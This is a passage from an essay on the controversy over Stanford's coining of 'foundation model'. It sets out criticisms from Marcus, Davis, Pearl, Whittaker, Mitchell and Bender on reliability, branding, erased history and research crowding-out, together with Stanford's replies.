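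Marcus and Davis thought the label was misleading and feared that other research would be crowded out, but they also criticized the report itself. They found "magical thinking" in it, such as the claim by Bommasani and colleagues that foundation models could help a surgical robot operate accurately, which came with no explanation of how. They also thought the report neglected other people's work. Although its authors included psychologists and linguists, it didn't suggest that AI researchers might use findings from those fields about thought and language. By Marcus and Davis's account, it also never mentioned overfitting, a model's tendency to memorize superficial patterns in its training data.

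Marcus and Davis were also concerned that foundation models had so far had only a modest practical impact, outside a few uses such as translation and web search. AI's famous successes had come from specialized systems, such as Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AlphaGo at the board game Go, and Libratus at poker. They saw no reason to think that foundation models could match these on their own, even in principle. Their point about practical impact has held up less well than their others.

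### Pearl's question and his own answer to it

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causal reasoning, asked on Twitter what scientific principle would let foundation models get around "the theoretical limitations of data-centric methods". Pearl argues that observational data alone cannot answer causal questions. If patients who took a drug recovered more often, for example, the drug may have worked, or doctors may have given it to healthier patients, and more hospital records of the same kind would not reveal which. His "ladder of causation" has observation on the bottom rung, the effects of interventions on the second, and counterfactuals, or what would have happened if someone had acted differently, on the third. If he is right that data from one rung cannot by themselves answer questions about a higher one, training larger models on more of the same data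 would not overcome the limitation.

Two years later Pearl gave a partial answer himself. He told his co-author Dana Mackenzie, in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), that he had had to reconsider his proof because he hadn't taken into account that text can contain causal information that people put there. He tried ChatGPT on an example from their book, in which a captain signals to a firing squad of two and both soldiers shoot. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one of them had held his fire. ChatGPT first responded that it is dangerous to shoot people. After more prompting, it gave what Pearl called an "A+ answer": the prisoner would still have died, because either shot was enough to kill him.

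Pearl did not think ChatGPT had a causal model. He said that if you gave it a problem about inoculation with the same causal structure, you would have to prompt it all over again. He placed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, at "level one and three-fourths", because the system learns the effects of moves it has tried but can't infer the effects of moves it hasn't. In January 2026 he was still arguing that LLMs won't lead to artificial general intelligence, according to the notes for the podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026).

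His concession matters more than his reservations. The mathematics is still sound, but it applies to observational data, and written text also contains many reports of other people's experiments and explanations. The claim that ChatGPT has no causal model rests on informal conversations with a 2023 system, and there was already some evidence against it. At the Santa Fe workshop, the Stanford linguist Chris Potts described experiments on BERT. In several cases, the interactions inside the network mirrored a causal model of the things it was processing.

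Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, objected in *Wired* that the name confused the discussion, because there was no clear path from these models to more general forms of AI. He later proposed a use for them, in which a language model suggests plans and separate software checks each one.

### Liang's admission

Stanford answered doubts about reliability by saying that foundations can be shaky and that a model is only one component of a system. This works as a defense of the English word, because a house with a bad foundation still has a foundation. But Marcus and Davis had anticipated this argument. They quoted the report's statement that its authors "do not fully understand the nature or quality of the foundation", and asked why, in that case, anyone would choose such a grand name.

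By 2022 Liang was conceding much more. He told the CS224U Podcast that "deep down" he felt there was "something fundamentally dissatisfying and missing about foundation models", namely logic and mathematical grounding. Engineers can build some systems in a way that guarantees they are correct, but he said the current foundation models would never be "correct by construction", because nobody constructs their abilities, which emerge from data. He was pessimistic about ever getting complete guarantees of robustness. When Potts suggested that people are also easy to trick, Liang replied that computers are reliable in ways that people never could be, and that "we should hold them to the bar of computers." Marcus and Davis had applied the same standard in their operating system example.

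Liang disagreed with them about what to do next. He focused entirely on foundation models because they had the most uncertainty and the most room for progress.

### Tools, proofs and hybrids

In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that newer versions of GPT had overcome most of the flaws on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus granted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. He may be right, but his claim is hard to test because no number of fixed examples would count against it.

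The currency question is more informative. Today's chatbots can answer it much as Siri did, by looking up the rate and having a calculator or a short program do the multiplication. Marcus and Davis were wrong that the models had no natural way to use a database, because a model that writes text can also write a query. But ordinary software still does the multiplication, and in 2025 Marcus said that systems of this kind vindicated "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

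Marcus has a point about combining approaches, though Stanford had recommended that too. Bommasani and Liang borrowed Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and suggested that foundation models could supply the first and other approaches the second. Developers later got a good deal of slow reasoning out of the same networks, which neither side had expected. They used reinforcement learning to train the networks to work through a problem at length before answering. This further training of a pretrained model counts as adaptation in Stanford's sense, and it owes little to the rules and symbols that Marcus had in mind.

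Mathematics now provides the hardest cases for Marcus and Davis's view that these models perform "parlor tricks". In 2026 AI models proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and computer proof checkers verified some of the proofs. These checkers are not neural networks. They apply fixed rules to every step, so the result doesn't depend on how the model came up with the proof. Kambhampati proposed the same division of labor between model and checker for planning.

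The critics were right that dependable results would need more than a pretrained network, but as Stanford had expected, the network was the part the rest was built on. The calculator and the proof checker are old tools that had no way to select what to calculate or which proof to try. Pretrained models made them useful for many new purposes. In some hybrids, the model has a smaller role. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) describes an MIT robot system in which one LLM spells out a vague request, another picks the details that matter, and a separate algorithm uses those details to plan the robot's motion.

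The complaint about reliability still has force for most work, which has no equivalent of a proof checker. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks, though two Claude models, from the company Anthropic, matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. These tasks are far harder than the example of the glass of juice, and falling short on them is different from the erratic foolishness that Marcus and Davis described in 2021. But in the research tasks the models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself is a poor substitute for a proof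 checker.

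## The charges of branding, hype and erased history

Malik, Marcus and Davis objected that the models didn't deserve the name. Other critics worried about the effects of the name itself, and would have objected to it even if the models had been perfectly reliable. They charged that the name was branding, that it implied the models were inevitable, and that it would bury earlier criticism and draw money and attention away from other research. They often didn't distinguish what Stanford intended from the effects the name would have regardless of anyone's intentions.

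### What a search for the new name would miss

Meredith Whittaker was then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She told Emerging Tech Brew that Stanford had "renamed something that already had a name", namely large language models. She called this "an attempt at erasure", saying that anyone who typed "foundation model" into Google would miss the history "that includes Timnit's being fired for critiquing large language models".

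The word "attempt" implies a motive, and the evidence for it is thin. Stanford's report cited "Stochastic Parrots" early and openly. The workshop program also makes it unlikely that the organizers wanted the history forgotten. According to Stanford CRFM's agenda, Mitchell opened the session on harms with a talk on "a Foundation of Inequity", which turned Stanford's metaphor against the models. James Zou of Stanford followed with a talk on anti-Muslim bias in "large language models", the older term.

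Stanford's Bommasani and Liang conceded in October 2021 that the new name might cause the history and criticism of LLMs to "be lessened or even erased". They thought this obliged people who used the name to bring up the history as well, but they didn't think it was a reason to call something an LLM when it wasn't one.

They also argued that the name gives the old criticism more weight, because a bias in the model becomes a fault in every product built on it. "Foundation" does draw attention to this in a way that "large language model" doesn't, but that only helps readers who already know the criticism. Whittaker worried about readers who would never encounter it, and Stanford could not make later writers supply the background.

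It is unclear whether Whittaker was right that the models already had a name. Emerging Tech Brew corrected its article after implying that all foundation models are LLMs. Mitchell thought the existing name was "base models". The term "large language model" was also fairly new to the public. Quanta Magazine (2025) noted in its introduction to an oral history of language research that its 2019 article on BERT had never used the phrase.

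Whittaker's prediction would have been most serious if "foundation model" had replaced "LLM", but "LLM" became very widely used. The oral history, based on interviews with 19 researchers, uses "LLM" throughout and covers much of the earlier argument. In it, Bender recalls that Gebru approached her because people at Google kept pushing for a bigger model than OpenAI's. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India recalls the whole field taking sides for or against "Stochastic Parrots", which was so stressful that she left Twitter. A reader in 2025 could easily find the criticism by searching for "LLM", though the oral history omits how Gebru came to leave Google. Whittaker's prediction better fits a lawyer who knows only the term "foundation model" from California's statute.

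### Critics who took up the name

Some critics adopted the term almost at once. In *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*, Blodgett and Madaio (2021) wrote that the models represent a paradigm shift if a recent Stanford report is to be believed. They briefly told readers that the name was new and "contested" and that it described existing types of models, which is roughly what Bommasani and Liang had asked people to do.

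*Fragile Foundations* (Washington, 2025), a critical report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, repeats Stanford's definition word for word and bases its title on Stanford's metaphor. Anne Washington, of Duke University, interviewed experts in late 2024 and compared how different developers build their models. She argues that companies train them on uncurated data, put profit before safety and keep outsiders from evaluating the results. One of her examples is the advice from Google's AI search to cook pizza with glue, which a journalist traced to a single Reddit post more than ten years old. Bender and colleagues had complained in 2021 about training data that came by way of Reddit, so this criticism continued after the change of name.

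The story of what happened to the critics survived less well, at least here. Washington's summary and introduction credit Stanford with the definition but mention neither Gebru nor "Stochastic Parrots". The new name may not be the reason, since the oral history in Quanta Magazine uses the old one and also omits the departures from Google. Whittaker seems to have conflated the arguments about data and power with the story of the departures. The arguments are easy to make again under a new name because the problems are still visible, but a writer has to know about the departures to mention them.

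Stanford's researchers have also used the term to criticize the industry. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. In December 2025 Bommasani, Liang and two colleagues published an article, "Transparency in AI is on the Decline". In its notice on the *Foundation Models* page, Stanford HAI accuses the industry of "withholding key information". This is hardly promotion, but complaining that companies are secretive about the models is milder than asking whether they should build them.

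### A "PR stunt" and "base models"

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, called the name "a brilliant … PR stunt" in a tweet that Marcus and Davis quoted with approval. They added that foundation models "certainly sound cooler" than pretrained language models.

Mitchell was still objecting in June 2022. In a tweet that the AI Now Institute later quoted, she reminded newcomers that "foundation models" was not a recognized term in machine learning. She wrote that Stanford had coined it alongside a center named for it and kept pushing it as *the* term for what everyone had "(reasonably) called 'base models'".

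She had her facts right about the coining, and Stanford had even considered "base model". Stanford chose the name partly for the impression it would make on outsiders, so "branding" is a fair word. That doesn't make the term dishonest or meaningless. In a discussion published by AIhub (2021), Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, said the term "caught in people's throats", and that if these models were our foundations, they were "foundations of sand". He also thought Stanford had given "a pretty good rationale" for it.

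Mitchell's point about recognition soon became outdated. Nazneen Rajani, who like Mitchell worked at Hugging Face, told Quanta Magazine that her manager called her soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He said the company had fired some of its researchers and the rest would work either on pretraining or on what comes after it. Rajani explained this as "building a foundation model" or taking one and teaching it to follow instructions. Mitchell would have said "base model" in both places. By 2025 Rajani could use Stanford's term without comment, as ordinary trade vocabulary.

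In 2023, AI Now went further than Riedl or Mitchell, saying that the word "foundational" was meant to equate the models, and the people promoting them, with "unquestionable scientific advancement". Stanford had avoided the word "foundational". AI Now also found it suspicious that Stanford had announced its center "in the wake of" "Stochastic Parrots", and dated the announcement to early 2022. The center actually opened in August 2021, only five months after Bender presented the paper, which makes the timing look more suspicious. But a simpler explanation for the timing is that the center and the paper were both reactions to the same race for larger models. Liang wanted a center because GPT-3 had impressed him, and Gebru wanted a paper because she saw Google trying to outdo OpenAI.

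AI Now also objected to "general-purpose AI", the term in the drafts of the European law. It said companies had used the term to argue for lighter regulation, claiming that a system without a defined purpose can't be held to the rules for any particular purpose. In its view, such terms hide that only the richest companies can afford to build the models. The institute mostly wrote "large-scale AI models" instead, which at least suggests the expense. By this standard, though, "foundation model" is no worse than "general-purpose AI".

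Axios's article on the day of the launch is mixed evidence on whether the name created hype. It introduced the center as "sounding a warning" about powerful and poorly understood systems, so at least one early reader took in the risks as Stanford had hoped. But it also described the models as the foundation of further AI *research*, the grander claim that Malik attacked and Stanford disowned.

The surge of public excitement came later and had another cause. Researchers in Quanta's oral history date it to ChatGPT, which anyone could try and which appeared fifteen months after Stanford's report. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University had spoken to a journalist only once or twice in her life before ChatGPT, and afterwards she was on *60 Minutes*. In the first half of 2023, Bender counted five working days on which no journalist contacted her. Most people who tried ChatGPT had presumably never heard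 of a foundation model.

Bender later objected, with Inie, to language that makes software sound human, such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating". Their paper, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (January 2026), doesn't mention "foundation model", but it revives an old complaint that applies to the term. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who name a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understands. He told them to call it G0034 and see whether they could convince anyone. "Foundation" is open to the same objection, since it names the role a model is supposed to play before anyone has shown that the model can play it, though it doesn't suggest a mind. Bender and Inie also recommend describing systems by what people use them for, and Bommasani and Liang would say that their term does this.

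### Stanford and the technology companies

The suspicion of branding drew on a suspicion of Stanford itself. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, published in late 2021, Whittaker argued that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control, not from scientific breakthroughs. She argued that universities that want to study such systems come to depend on those companies, which gives the companies influence over what researchers find. She compared this to the American military's hold on science during the Cold War. Someone who shares this view would not expect a Stanford center to be neutral about the companies' main product.

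Chris Potts, who had worked on the Stanford report, was surprised to see this view on Twitter. He told the CS224U Podcast in 2022 that he had thought of the center as a counterweight to the big technology companies, with funding that was "a drop in the bucket" next to theirs, but that the public seemed to see "power cheering on power". Bommasani granted that Stanford may be closer to Google than to a poorly funded university. He said that the report was "not really a byproduct of any funding", and that the text could have included this.

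Bommasani answers the crude version of the charge, in which a sponsor pays for a flattering report, but Whittaker's version doesn't require a sponsor. Potts himself mentioned the ties that come from students getting jobs and money, and thought the best he could do was act as if they didn't bind him. He may well do so, but outsiders can't check.

### Whether "don't" was a possible answer

Emerging Tech Brew reported that Bender also responded to the workshop on Twitter, asking, "Is 'Don't' a possible answer here?" She then asked whether industry would listen if universities and governments gave that answer.

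Riedl had seen the same problem in the name. The rest of his tweet reads, "It presupposes them as inevitable to any future in AI". This is a sharper point than the remark about public relations, and Stanford's usual defense doesn't answer it. When Liang warned that the foundations were shaky, he was still assuming that something would be built on them.

The workshop program supports Bender's criticism. Stanford CRFM listed ten questions for discussion, including who might benefit most from the models, how to reduce their unfair effects, who is responsible when they cause harm, and what norms should apply to their release. None was about whether anyone should build them. The invitation said principles were needed because future AI systems "will likely rely heavily on foundation models". Five months earlier, "Stochastic Parrots" had asked whether ever larger language models were inevitable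 or necessary.

In October Bommasani and Liang replied that "the current trajectory for foundation models is not inevitable." They wanted developers to respect the rights of people whose data they use, instead of scraping indiscriminately. They also wanted wider access to the models and less power for large companies. In the podcast the following spring, Bommasani found "inevitable" an odd word for things that already exist. Potts said more bluntly that the models were inevitable *because* they exist, and that people who had seen the good in them might not want to give them up.

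All of this concerns how to build the models, whereas Bender had asked whether to build them. GPT-3's existence didn't settle whether a school or a clinic should use it. Emerging Tech Brew mentioned an experiment in which GPT-3 completed a sentence about Muslims with violent language more than 60% of the time. Someone could reasonably conclude from this that certain products should not go ahead, without wanting to abolish the technology. Stanford's position doesn't rule that out, but the program didn't treat deciding against a model or product as a separate option.

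The second half of Bender's question was harder for everyone to answer, and neither Stanford nor Whittaker had a way to make the companies wait. Stanford's main remedy for industry's dominance was to give more people access to models and computing power. Whittaker replied on Twitter that this could also strengthen "the few companies that gatekeep these resources", since universities that need more computing power might have to get it from them.

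### The oxygen in the room

Marcus and Davis ended their list of concerns by charging that the report promoted tunnel vision. They borrowed an image from Bender, who had tweeted that exaggerated claims "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. Bender's thread was about large language models and overpromising, and Marcus and Davis applied it to foundation models. They didn't mind if "some random person" liked foundation models, but they worried that the whole field takes notice when a leading university like Stanford puts so much effort into them without seriously considering alternatives. They complained, for instance, that the report left out several established machine learning methods, such as clustering and support vector machines.

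Malik made a calmer version of the argument. He wrote that any long-term research plan has to divide effort between exploiting what already works and exploring what might. After more than forty years in AI, he thought the field regularly puts too much into its current approach and misses the next big idea "in some neglected part of the intellectual landscape". His example was AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognizing images in 2012 brought a long-unfashionable method back into favor. He wrote that universities should "let a thousand flowers bloom" whatever the big companies did.

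Bommasani and Liang answered that attention to foundation models "need not displace or deprioritize other types of research". Members of the center did work unrelated to the models or at odds with them, and many remained skeptical. Bommasani later added that the report deliberately left out causal and symbolic methods because it was not a survey of all of AI. That is a fair reply to the complaint about clustering. But the larger worry was about researchers elsewhere, who would be deciding what to work on and what would get funded. The varied interests of people at Stanford are weak evidence about those researchers.

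Later accounts support the worry. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that many projects "were dropped on the floor" when BERT came out. Anna Rogers remembers her research group deciding it had to work on BERT because BERT was trending. The Yale linguist R. Thomas McCoy said that after ChatGPT, whole types of research became uninteresting or impractical for academics. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, walked the halls of a leading conference in December 2023 and saw nothing but "prompting and evaluation of language models".

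None of these people blames Stanford's name. The projects that Michael saw abandoned ended before the name existed, and the later ones ended because a chatbot could suddenly do what they were meant to do. Chris Callison-Burch, also at Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on his students' dissertation topics and found that he could probably reproduce five years' work in a month. A different name in 2021 would not have prevented that. The name may have slightly influenced some grants and hiring, but the oral history contains no evidence either way.

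There were gains too. Potts told his Stanford students that ten years earlier he would have stopped anyone who proposed an unusual project without 10,000 labeled examples. Now a student who speaks Turkish could write a few hundred questions and start developing a system to answer them. McCoy said that debates in linguistics that had long been philosophical could suddenly be tested by experiment. But he would still get the most joy from studying "interesting corners of grammar and human cognition", and he finds that faculty who work near AI now get typecast as AI people.
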